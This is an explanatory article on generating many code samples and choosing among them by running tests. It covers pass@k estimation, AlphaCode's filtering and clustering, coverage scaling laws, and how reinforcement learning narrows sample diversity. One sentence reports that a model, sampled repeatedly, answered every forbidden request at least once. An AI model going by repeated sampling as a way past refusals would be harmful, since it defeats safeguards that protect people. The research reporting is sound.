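# Sampling many programs and selecting by execution in code generation

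## Generating many programs and choosing one by running them

A language model that writes code can produce a wrong program on one try and a right one on the next. In sampling with selection by execution, a system has the model write many programs for the same task, runs them, discards those that fail tests, and returns one or a few of the rest. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this might help. OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short Python problems when it wrote one program per problem. When it wrote 100 per problem, at least one was right on 70.2% of the problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that used this method in programming contests, sampling up to a million programs per problem and submitting at most ten.

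Generating at least one correct program among a hundred is little use to a person who cannot tell which programs are correct. The method therefore depends on selection, and the important measure is how often a real system picks a correct program when the samples include one.

Each program the model writes for a task is a *candidate*, and all the candidates for one task form the *candidate pool*. The *selector* is the entire rule for choosing which program or programs from the pool to return.

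### Why the same task gives different programs

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each step's probabilities depend on the tokens already in the text, so a different draw early on can lead to a different loop or a different algorithm.

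A setting called temperature controls how much the sampled programs vary. Near zero, the model takes the most probable token every time, while higher values flatten the probabilities so that less likely tokens turn up more often (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*). The best setting depends on how many tries the model gets. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single try and 0.8 was best when one success in 100 tries was enough, because higher temperatures produce more varied programs.

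Even at temperature zero, a model rarely gives identical text every time in practice. In an experiment from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The texts differ because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

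Selecting by execution requires candidates that behave differently, so differences in the text of the code alone may be of little use. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero wrote 6 to 11 different versions per experiment. All were correct, and they differed in variable names, comments and layout. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond Pass@k* about larger pools, which can fill up with near-copies of one implementation.

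### Tests, and who may see them

A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program must give. Chen and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes every test in the task's suite. They did not judge programs by comparing their text with a reference solution, because BLEU, a standard measure of overlap in wording, often gave wrong programs higher scores than correct ones. They ran all the programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because nobody had read the code beforehand.

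The paper's appendix shows some actual pools of eight candidate programs. One task asks for a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the examples in its description include 1, which is not prime. Five of the eight candidates are wrong. Three of them use the same loop, which checks every possible divisor from 2 upwards and returns "prime" if it finds none. For the input 1 there are no divisors to check, so the loop returns "prime". A fourth makes the same mistake in longer code, and the fifth is an empty placeholder. Running the candidates on the example from the description exposes all five.

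Examples of this kind, which come with the task and are visible to anyone attempting it, are called *example tests*. Programming contests also have *hidden tests*, which are kept on the contest server and determine whether a submission is accepted. Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on contest problems with an average of 1.7 example tests each. They let a selector use whatever a human competitor could use, which includes example tests but not hidden tests. A selector with access to the hidden tests could run every candidate against them and submit one that passes, so the score would depend only on whether the pool contained a correct program. A user with a new task would also have no such tests. A selector may also run *generated tests*, which a model or tool writes for the task at hand, but these are not guaranteed to be correct.

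Hidden tests can also miss wrong programs, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. A wrong program that passes them is called a *false positive*. Published scores nearly always count a program as correct if it passes the hidden tests. When Li and colleagues read accepted solutions to 50 problems from HumanEval, the 164-problem benchmark released with Codex, they judged about 30% of the solutions wrong.

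### One task from start to finish

Suppose a model must write a program that counts how many different values occur more than once in a list of whole numbers. The task description has one example test, in which [1, 2, 2, 3] must give 1. The model writes five candidate programs.

| Candidate | What it does | [1, 2, 2, 3] (must give 1) | [5, 5, 5] | [4, 1, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tallies each value, counts the tallies above one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
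| B | Subtracts the number of different values from the length | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | Sorts the list, counts runs longer than one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Counts the different values | 3 | not run | not run |
| E | Counts neighbouring pairs that are equal | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The selector first runs each program on the example test and eliminates D, which returns 3. The other four pass, although B and E are wrong, so a random choice among them would be correct half the time.

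The selector then generates new inputs. The correct outputs for these are unknown, but the selector can still compare the candidates' outputs with each other. On [5, 5, 5], A and C return 1, while B and E return 2. On [4, 1, 4], A and C agree again, but B returns 1 and E returns 0. Candidates that give the same outputs on the same inputs form a *behaviour cluster*, so A and C share a cluster, and B and E are each in their own. The selector takes the largest cluster and returns either member, say A, which is correct.

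This works because a program can be wrong in many ways and B and E happen to be wrong in different ones, which isn't guaranteed. Another of the Codex pools is for a function that must split a string into words at commas and spaces. Four of its eight candidates split only at spaces and leave the commas in, and only one candidate is correct. Choosing the largest cluster would therefore select a wrong program. An example test with a comma in it would have removed all four beforehand, which is a good reason to filter before grouping.

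### pass@1, pass@k and the estimator

*pass@1* is the probability that a single sampled candidate is correct, averaged over tasks. *pass@k* is the share of tasks for which at least one of k candidates is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls pass@k coverage and distinguishes it from precision, the ability to identify the correct candidates among those generated.

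pass@k takes a perfect selector for granted. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that already knows the unit tests and picks the best of the k samples. It is a ceiling on what selection from the pool can achieve, and a usable system will normally score below it. The ceiling can also be very high without meaning much. As Brown and colleagues note, any model that gives every possible text some probability above zero would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples.

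The obvious way to measure pass@k is to sample k candidates per task and check whether any of them is correct. Each task then contributes a bare yes or no, and the result jumps around from run to run. Chen and colleagues introduced the estimator that is now standard. They sample n candidates per task, with n larger than k (they used n = 200 for k up to 100), count the c that are correct, and compute

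pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts all the groups of k candidates that one could draw from the n. The numerator counts the groups with no correct candidate in them. If fewer than k candidates are wrong, no such group exists and the value is 1. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

Suppose that 2 of 10 candidates are correct and k is 3. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain only wrong candidates, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.53. For the same task, pass@1 is 2/10 = 0.2.

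A simpler way to estimate pass@k is to take the measured pass@1, p̂, and compute 1 − (1 − p̂)^k, which here gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is too low on average. Suppose each candidate has a 0.2 chance of being correct, so the true pass@3 is 0.488. A pool of ten will sometimes contain no correct candidates and sometimes four. The estimate is 0.49 too low in the first case but only 0.30 too high in the second, because the formula's curve flattens as p̂ grows. Over all possible pools of ten, the estimate averages 0.451.

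The estimator averages exactly 0.488. This follows from the count c having a binomial distribution with success chance p. Multiplying the probability of each c by its fraction of all-wrong groups gives a term with coefficient C(n − k, c). These terms sum over c to (1 − p)^k, the chance that k fresh candidates all fail.

All of this requires n to be the number of independent attempts at the task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises benchmark code for coding agents that sets n to the number of unit tests instead. A single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then earns a pass@5 of 0.976, even though it is incorrect. The similarly named pass^k, which *From Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports beside pass@k, requires *all* k candidates to be correct.

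### How much a selector recovers

Contests allow more than one submission, so Li and colleagues use *n@k*, the share of tasks solved when the system samples k candidates and submits at most n of them. This n is not the n in the estimator. AlphaCode's setting is 10@k. If the system may submit every candidate, n equals k and the measure is the same as pass@k.

At the other end, with one submission, n@k is the *selected accuracy*: the share of tasks for which the program that the selector returns is correct. Two more quantities put that figure in context. The *oracle gap* is pass@k minus pass@1, the most that selection from a pool of k can add. The *recovered share* is the part of the gap that a selector actually closes:

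recovered share = (selected accuracy − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

If pass@1 is 40% and pass@k is 80% on a set of 100 tasks, picking a candidate at random from each pool would solve 40 tasks on average, and a perfect selector would solve 80. A selector that solves 60 closes 20 points of that 40-point gap, so its recovered share is 50%. Of the 40 tasks it misses, 20 are generation failures, the term *Semantic Voting* (2026) uses for tasks with no correct candidate in the pool. The other 20 are selection failures, where the pool had a correct candidate but the selector chose an incorrect one.

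This selector succeeded on 60 of the 80 tasks where success was possible, or 75%, but random picking would already score 50% on that measure. The recovered share is zero for a selector that does no better than random picking. Researchers use the same idea under other names. Mächtle and colleagues, for instance, report how much of the "oracle-random gap" each of their selectors closes. In the Codex experiments, a version of the model with further training had a pass@1 of 37.7% and a pass@100 of 77.5%. Picking the candidate with the highest average token probability, without running anything, gave 44.5%, a recovered share of about 17%.

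The recovered share is negative when the selector does worse than chance. It also depends on k, the number of candidates. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers, raising k from five to eight increased the oracle's score from 86.42% to 87.58% but did not improve the accuracy of the selected programs. The recovered share therefore fell, although the selector got no worse.

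The gain from selection is a net figure. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) compares each selector with returning the first sample, and counts rescued and spoiled tasks separately. One language model that chose among five candidates rescued 199 tasks on which the first sample was wrong and spoiled 98 on which it was right, for a net gain of 101. A selector that rarely overrules the first sample can achieve a similar net gain with far less risk of replacing a correct answer.

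### Selecting is different from repairing

The ceiling holds only while the pool stays fixed. In a third Codex pool, the task is to count the vowels in a word, where "y" counts only at the end. All eight candidates are wrong, so no selector can get a correct program out of that pool. Seven treat "y" as always a vowel or never one, and the eighth returns 0 for every word.

A repair system could produce a program that was not among the original eight. It would run a candidate, show the model the failed test, and ask for a corrected version. Hu distinguishes selection, which can capture only the improvement already present among the samples, from repair, whose gain also depends on what the model writes next. A system that does both can therefore beat the pass@k of its original pool. A recovered share above 100% would be evidence of repair, since selection alone cannot produce one.

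## AlphaCode: a million samples reduced to ten submissions

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. It tested the system on Codeforces, a programming contest website that penalizes every wrong submission. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) presents mass sampling and filtering as a substitute for the human routine of debugging and retesting. AlphaCode generated a great many programs and discarded nearly all of them, without repairing any that failed.

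For each problem, the system worked as follows:

1. It sampled up to a million programs.
2. It ran them on the example tests and dropped every program that failed.
3. A second model wrote 50 new test inputs. The system ran up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on these inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs matched.
4. It submitted one program from each group, beginning with the largest group, up to ten programs in all.

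### Getting a million different programs

The largest AlphaCode model had 41 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on public code from GitHub and then on past contest problems with correct and incorrect human submissions. Above each problem statement, they put labels giving a difficulty rating, tags such as "greedy" or "number theory", the programming language, and whether the submission was correct. The model learned to write programs that fit these labels, so the team could later vary its output by changing the labels.

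For a new problem, every sample was conditioned on the label for a correct solution. Half the samples were in Python and half in C++. The rating was chosen at random between 800 and 3500, and the tags from the 50 most popular combinations. AlphaCode could not use the true ratings and tags, because Codeforces publishes them only after a contest ends.

Random tags worked at least as well as the true ones, even though they will often be wrong for the problem. With a one-billion-parameter model and 1,024 samples per problem, the system solved 13.5% of problems when each sample had its own random tags and 13.3% when every sample had the true tags, a difference too small to mean much. When all of a problem's samples shared one random set of tags, it solved 11.9%, so the benefit seems to come from variety.

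A tag can change the algorithm the model writes. One Codeforces problem gives a prime number and asks for two different divisors that leave the same remainder. The model wrote a loop that searches for a pair when given the tag "brute force", and a program that prints a valid pair directly when given "number theory". In about 2,000 samples per tag, it solved the problem 9 times with "brute force" and 29 times with "number theory". Nobody knows in advance which tag will help, but a large pool of samples can include all of them.

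Li and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.25, which they describe as relatively high. The number is low because, during training, they divided the model's raw scores by 0.2 before turning them into probabilities. Sampling at 0.2 would therefore reproduce the probabilities that the model had learned, and 0.25 flattens them a little, as 1.25 would for an ordinary model. The solve rate barely changed over a wide range of temperatures.

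The AlphaCode team prioritized speed when choosing the model's design. The one-billion-parameter version could generate 4.74 programs per second on one of Google's AI chips, compared with 0.37 for a more conventional design that solved about as many problems. At those rates, generating a million programs for a single problem takes about 59 chip-hours instead of about 750.

### What the example tests remove

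On average across the problems, only 0.73% of the largest model's programs passed the example tests, or about 7,300 in a pool of a million. But some problems had tens of thousands of passing programs, and about one in ten had none.

Passing the example tests is much easier than solving the problem. With a million samples per problem, the largest model wrote at least one program that passed the example tests for 108 of the 117 validation problems (92.3%), which Li and colleagues used for tuning. With clustering, it solved 40 of the 117 (34.2%). On the other 68 of those 108 problems, some programs passed the example tests but none of the submissions passed the hidden tests.

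The Codeforces problem Backspace shows how easily a wrong program can pass an example test. It asks whether someone typing one string could end up with another by sometimes pressing backspace instead of a letter. The example test contains four pairs of strings, and the answer to each is YES or NO. A program that guessed would get all four right one time in 16, so many wrong programs among a million samples can pass by luck. The hidden tests include more than a hundred further cases with longer strings, and a program that guessed would almost certainly fail them.

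### Grouping the survivors

After filtering, the system may still have thousands of programs for only ten submissions. Many of them behave the same way despite differences in their code, so ten chosen at random could include several with the same mistake. To avoid this, the system clusters programs by behaviour and submits one from each cluster before submitting a second from any.

Comparing programs' behaviour requires more inputs than the problem statement supplies, so Li and colleagues trained a separate model to generate test inputs from the statement. These inputs sometimes break the problem's rules, but they can still be useful because clustering only requires checking whether two programs give the same output.

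Suppose a problem promises a sorted list of whole numbers and asks how many different values it contains. Three programs pass the example test, and the last of them is wrong:

| Program | [1, 2, 2, 3] (example test) | [1, 1, 4] (valid) | [3, 1, 3] (invalid, not sorted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects the values in a set and counts them | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Starts at one and adds one whenever the value changes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
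| Subtracts the first value from the last and adds one | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The list [3, 1, 3] breaks the promise, so the problem defines no correct answer for it. It still separates the subtracting program from the other two, but it also separates those two from each other, even though both are correct for every list the problem allows. An invalid input can therefore split a cluster of correct programs into smaller ones. With ten submissions, AlphaCode may still submit a program from one of these smaller clusters.

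Li and colleagues also found that submitting programs in order from the largest cluster to the smallest worked best, perhaps because wrong programs differ from each other more than correct ones do.

The team tried clustering with more test inputs and more programs, but performance did not improve beyond 50 inputs and 8,192 programs. When tens of thousands of programs passed filtering on a problem, most of them were therefore never clustered.

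### The gain from clustering

The table gives 10@k scores. The largest model appears as 41B and the one-billion-parameter model as 1B.

| Model and problem set | Selector | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41B, validation | Filtering | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41B, validation | Filtering and clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| 41B, test | Filtering | 15.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% | – |
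| 41B, test | Filtering and clustering | 16.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% | – |
| 1B, validation | Filtering | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 1B, validation | Filtering and clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

On the validation problems, clustering helped the 41B model about as much as drawing ten times as many samples. The model reached 31.8% with 100,000 samples and clustering, and needed a million samples to match that with filtering alone. The gains were smaller on the test set, 165 newer problems that the team had not used for tuning. With 1,000 samples, clustering added 4.1 points on the validation set and 0.8 on the test set. The test results are the safer guide, because Li and colleagues tuned the clustering on the validation problems and their 41B figures come from a single trained model. On the test set, clustering added about two points for the larger pools of samples.

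The 1B figures average over several trained copies of the model, and they show more clearly when clustering helps. It made no difference with 1,000 samples but added 4.2 points with a million. This is roughly what one would expect from the filtering step, since about 0.59% of the 1B model's programs pass the example tests. A set of 1,000 samples therefore leaves about six programs on average, and the system can usually submit them all. A million samples leave about 5,900, so the choice of which ten to submit matters a great deal.

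With a million samples, five earlier improvements to the 1B model's training and prompts together added 4.6 points. Clustering alone added nearly as much, without changing the model that writes the programs.

### How far this was from perfect selection

Li and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing from the 1B model's programs as the number of samples grew. When the system picked ten programs at random, extra samples made no difference. With filtering, the solve rate rose to about 24% at a million samples, and adding clustering raised that to about 28%. The fourth measure, pass@k, is the score a perfect selector would get, and it was well above the others.

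They call the remaining gap large but don't quantify it. An interview-preparation post, *You’re in a Senior AI Engineer interview at DeepMind*, gives AlphaCode's pass@k as above 40% and its 10@k as 30%, but doesn't specify the model or the number of samples. If the 40% applies to these curves, clustering fell at least 12 points short of perfect selection at a million samples. AlphaCode would then have solved at most about 70% of the problems it had written a correct program for. The post is weak evidence, so these figures are rough.

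The shape of the curves is easier to pin down, and a little arithmetic explains most of it. Take one problem, and suppose that a fraction a of the samples pass the example tests and a fraction q of those are correct. A pool of k samples then has about ak survivors. If there are ten or fewer, the system submits them all and does as well as a perfect selector. If there are many more than ten, it has to choose, and with a random choice its chance of solving the problem is about

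1 − (1 − q)^10

The pool size k does not appear in this formula. More sampling brings in correct and incorrect survivors in the same proportion, so ten random survivors are no more likely to include a correct one. If a is 0.5% and q is 5%, the chances of solving the problem are:

| Samples | Average survivors | Ten random programs | Ten random survivors | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
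| 1,000 | 5 | 0.25% | 22% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.25% | 40% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.25% | 40% | over 99.9% |

On this problem, filtering stops benefiting from new samples between 1,000 and 10,000, while the chance that the pool contains a correct program keeps rising. The curve for a whole benchmark levels off more gradually. As the pool grows, the first few samples for harder problems pass the filter, which makes up for the easier problems that have stopped improving. Clustering can exceed the 40% limit because it does not choose at random and only needs a correct program to be in one of the ten largest clusters.

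The measured gains follow this pattern. With filtering alone, the first tenfold increase in the 1B model's samples added 4.9 points, the next 4.2 and the last 2.7. With clustering, the gains were 5.8, 6.1 and 4.3, so the slowdown came later. Meanwhile, pass@k kept rising by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase, but even at that rate, each further gain requires ten times as many samples as the one before.

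Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, fitted curves to AlphaCode's results to estimate how far extra sampling could replace training. With ten submissions, a developer could train with about a tenth of the compute and make up for it with roughly 28 times as much compute for sampling. More sampling beyond that did not help. With unlimited submissions (pass@k), the fitted curve implied that a millionfold increase in sampling could make up for a thousandfold reduction in training. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in this second estimate because it extrapolates far beyond the data, and they suspect that pass@k would eventually level off too.

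### Ten contests on Codeforces

Li and colleagues also simulated entering AlphaCode in the ten Codeforces contests of December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They assumed 7,500 AI chips sampling programs throughout each contest and combined samples from the 41B model and a 9B model. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average, close to the median competitor. They estimated its Codeforces rating at 1238, which would put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

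The 54.3% is an average over three runs. For the second and third, the team reused the programs from the first, shuffled them, and wrote new inputs for the clustering. They also tried these two runs without the limit of ten submissions. AlphaCode then ranked in the top 48.8% and averaged 28.8 submissions per solved problem, compared with 2.4 under the limit.

Removing the submission limit improved AlphaCode's average ranking by about 2.5 points in the two runs that had an unlimited version, less than the 5.5-point difference between the headline figures. The headline average for ten submissions also includes the first run, which was the weakest at 60.3% and had no unlimited version. The other two runs averaged about 51.4% with ten submissions.

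The average of 28.8 submissions per success combines two very different groups. The paper's appendix lists the wrong submissions before each of the 42 successes in the two unlimited runs. In 35 of these, AlphaCode needed ten submissions or fewer, and 2.4 on average. The other seven averaged about 160 submissions, because the selector had ranked the correct program in the pool below tenth place. With ten submissions, the selector therefore succeeded in 35 of the 42 cases where the pool is known to have contained a correct program, or 83%. The true rate may be lower, because the pools for some unsolved problems may have contained correct programs that AlphaCode never submitted.

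Selection could be difficult even on easy problems. In its first run, AlphaCode failed to solve a problem rated 800, the lowest rating Codeforces gives. It solved the same problem after 345 wrong submissions in the second run and after seven in the third. The samples were the same each time, so the results differed only because of changes in their order, the clustering inputs and the random choices within clusters.

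AlphaCode also had an advantage that a live competitor would not have. Some problems accept several answers, which makes it hard to filter programs by comparing their output with the example. For these problems, the team replaced the example output with the one that human solutions most often gave. This affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved.

### AlphaCode 2

In December 2023 the company, by then called Google DeepMind, released a successor, described in the *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023). AlphaCode 2 follows the same basic steps as AlphaCode but uses a much stronger model, Gemini Pro. The team trained several versions of Gemini Pro on contest problems and generated up to a million samples across them, with a random temperature for each sample. They dropped Python because the C++ programs were better.

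AlphaCode 2's filtering removed about 95% of the samples, compared with 99% for AlphaCode, and left an average of 50,000 programs per problem. Like AlphaCode, it then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on new inputs and kept the ten largest clusters. AlphaCode had picked a program at random from each cluster, but AlphaCode 2 used a second Gemini model to score each program between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be correct, and submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster. Scoring can help when a cluster mixes correct and incorrect programs that the test inputs failed to separate, but not when every correct program is outside the ten largest clusters.

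AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 contests with up to ten submissions per problem, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of the human entrants and that AlphaCode would have done better than 46%. Newer contest systems have outperformed both.

The team published no results without the scoring model, so its contribution is unknown. But the sample counts strongly suggest that better programs mattered more than better selection. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode with a million. If 5% of those 100 samples pass the example tests, about five programs remain, and the system can submit them all. Clustering and scoring would then have made almost no difference on a typical problem, so most of the ten-thousandfold reduction in samples must have come from the model that wrote the programs.

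AlphaCode 2's solve rate still rose by a roughly steady amount with each tenfold increase in samples. But Google DeepMind considered the system too expensive to run at scale and too reliant on being able to filter out obviously bad programs. When a human programmer helped with the filtering by specifying extra properties that a correct program should have, its score rose above the 90th percentile.

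A month later, *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) described an alternative that needed less computation, in which GPT-4 followed a fixed series of steps for each problem. It solved 29% of the test problems in AlphaCode's dataset with five final programs per problem, while AlphaCode had solved 29.6% with 100,000 samples and ten submissions per problem. GPT-4 was a newer general-purpose model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Other researchers could not rerun AlphaCode to find out, because DeepMind had released the dataset but not a complete working system.

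## How the chance of sampling a correct program grows

AlphaCode's pass@k, the highest score any selector could reach, rose slowly, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in samples. The chance of success on any single task rises much faster, but the benchmark average rises slowly because it combines tasks of very different difficulty.

### One task, and the average of many

If p is the chance that a single candidate is correct for a given task, the chance that at least one of k independent candidates is correct is

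1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sampled program is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. While k is much smaller than 1/p, this chance is close to kp, so doubling the samples nearly doubles it. It then levels off as it approaches 1. When p is small, about 3/p samples give a 95% chance of a correct program. A task with p = 0.001 therefore needs about 3,000 samples, while a task with p = 0.5 needs five.

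Here is a benchmark made up of just those two tasks:

| Samples | Task with p = 0.5 | Task with p = 0.001 | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The easy task is solved after ten samples, and the average then barely rises until there are enough samples to start solving the hard task. With many tasks spread over the whole range of difficulty, additional samples keep solving new ones, so the average rises steadily.

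The example also shows why pass@1 does not determine pass@k. Two tasks with p = 0.25 each would have the same pass@1 as this benchmark, but their coverage would reach 94% after ten samples.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured such curves on five sets of tasks. For programming, they used 140 problems from CodeContests, the dataset released with AlphaCode. Each model generated 10,000 Python programs per problem at a temperature of 0.6, with two solved examples in the prompt.

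Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, had a pass@1 of 0.02% and a pass@10,000 of 7.1%. At 0.02%, about 280 of its 1.4 million programs were correct. If the chance of a correct program had been 0.02% on every problem, 10,000 samples per problem would have solved about 86% of the problems. The model solved about 7%, or ten problems, so nearly all of its correct programs were for a small part of the benchmark.

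Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their curves. With c for coverage,

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are numbers fitted to each model and set of tasks. Both are negative when coverage climbs towards 100%. The fit was poor in places, most clearly for one model writing formal mathematical proofs. On a logarithmic scale of samples, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted left or right. Going from one level of coverage to another therefore took about the same multiple of samples for a weak model as for a stronger one in its family.

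With more samples, the small model Llama-3-8B overtook GPT-4o's single-try score on CodeContests. But for the same amount of computation, the 70-billion-parameter Llama nearly always did better on this benchmark than the 8-billion-parameter one.

Faulty tests make coverage look lower than it is. Some CodeContests problems allow several correct answers but have tests that accept only one, and some test inputs violate the problem's constraints. For 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

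### Why the average follows a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain where the formula comes from. On a single task, the chance that every sample fails shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, k. If that chance is 90% after some number of samples, it is 35% after ten times as many and 0.003% after a hundred times as many. The average of this chance over tasks falls much more slowly, as a power of k.

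After k samples, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with p below about 1/k. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many tasks have a very small p. Suppose that near zero the density of tasks is C·p^(s−1), for some constants C and s. The share of tasks still unsolved after k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k, and for small p this is close to e^(−kp). The average then works out as

∫ e^(−kp) · C·p^(s−1) dp = C·Γ(s)·k^(−s)

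where Γ(s), the gamma function, is a constant for a given s. If s is 0.3, ten times as many samples halve the unsolved share. When few tasks remain unsolved, the unsolved share is nearly equal to −log(c), which gives Brown and colleagues' formula with b = −s. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of pile-up of tasks near zero.

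They tested the explanation on mathematics problems and on attempts to get models to answer forbidden requests, but not on code. One model answered every forbidden request at least once within the sampling budget. There was no large group of requests that it almost never answered, and its success rate rose faster than a power law, as the explanation predicts.

The result also makes it possible to forecast coverage with less compute. One can estimate p for each task from a modest number of samples, fit a distribution to those estimates and calculate pass@k from it, rather than extending the coverage curve. On synthetic data, this cut the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold.

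Neither method can distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one. If 10,000 samples all fail, p is probably below 0.0003, but it could be 0.0001 or effectively zero. The older Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems with 10,000 samples each, and those results can't show whether a million would have helped. The theorem also describes the end of the curve, where most tasks are already solved, so for a model at 7% coverage the formula is only a convenient fit.

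### What makes samples differ

Two models can have the same pass@1 and very different coverage. Suppose each has a pass@1 of 50% on a set of ten tasks. One has p = 0.5 on every task, so ten samples per task give it 99.9% coverage. The other writes the same program every time it attempts a given task and is right on only five of the tasks, so its coverage stays at 50% however many samples are drawn. Near-copies of a program add little coverage because they usually pass or fail together.

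Brown and colleagues relied on temperature alone to vary their samples, but raising it has a limited effect. Le Bronnec and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 2 on a small Qwen model they had trained on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Pass@100 rose from 90.0% to 92.4%, and pass@1 fell.

Varying the prompt can do more, because it changes p. Suppose one prompt gives p = 0.02 on the first of two tasks and zero on the second, and another prompt does the reverse. A hundred samples from either prompt give an average coverage of 43%, while fifty from each give 64%. AlphaCode's random tags worked this way, and so does sampling from several models, provided that they fail on different tasks. If one prompt or model is better on every task, splitting the budget lowers coverage.

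### What reinforcement learning does to the curve

Developers now train most strong coding models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model writes several answers to each task, often eight, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method rewards success on a single try, and researchers disagree about its effect on coverage.

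Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with a few samples, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as k grew. One run on competition mathematics shows the change over time, on 821 problems kept out of training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Oracle gap |
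|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 points |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 43.2 points |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 39.5 points |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 35.6 points |

Most of the narrowing is an improvement, because the model now solves problems in one try that once took many. But about five points of it come from problems the model no longer solves in 256 tries.

Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in code. They tested two trained models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. For one of them, they list which of about fifty consecutive problems it could solve. The starting model solved 23 of these problems. The trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model couldn't solve, but it failed on four that the starting model had solved.

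Less random sampling explains only part of the loss in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained mathematics model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame diversity collapse on the choice of training problems. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its p for that problem is probably not tiny. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already within about 10^−15 of 1. More training on that problem can improve pass@1 but not pass@256, and it keeps concentrating probability on the answers that are already most likely. In a run of 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

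The argument is slightly too strong, because one success can be luck. A problem with p = 0.001 produces a success in eight tries about 0.8% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 23%, so training on it could still help. But the experiments support the main claim. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes such problems as a dead end for standard training because there is no correct answer to reinforce, but making the wrong answers less likely can apparently be enough to improve pass@256.

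Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in an answer where variety disappears. They used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, because a computer can list every solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5% and pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The model no longer began its answers in certain ways. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation of a neglected kind of solution, the model completed a solution of that kind 21% of the time, compared with 1.8% unaided.

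Blending some of the model's later layers with those from step 50 restored the variety, raising the share of possible solutions found by 37% with no loss in pass@1. Asking for a different method in the prompt did not restore it. If code behaves similarly, a trained model may still be able to finish an algorithm that it never starts on its own.

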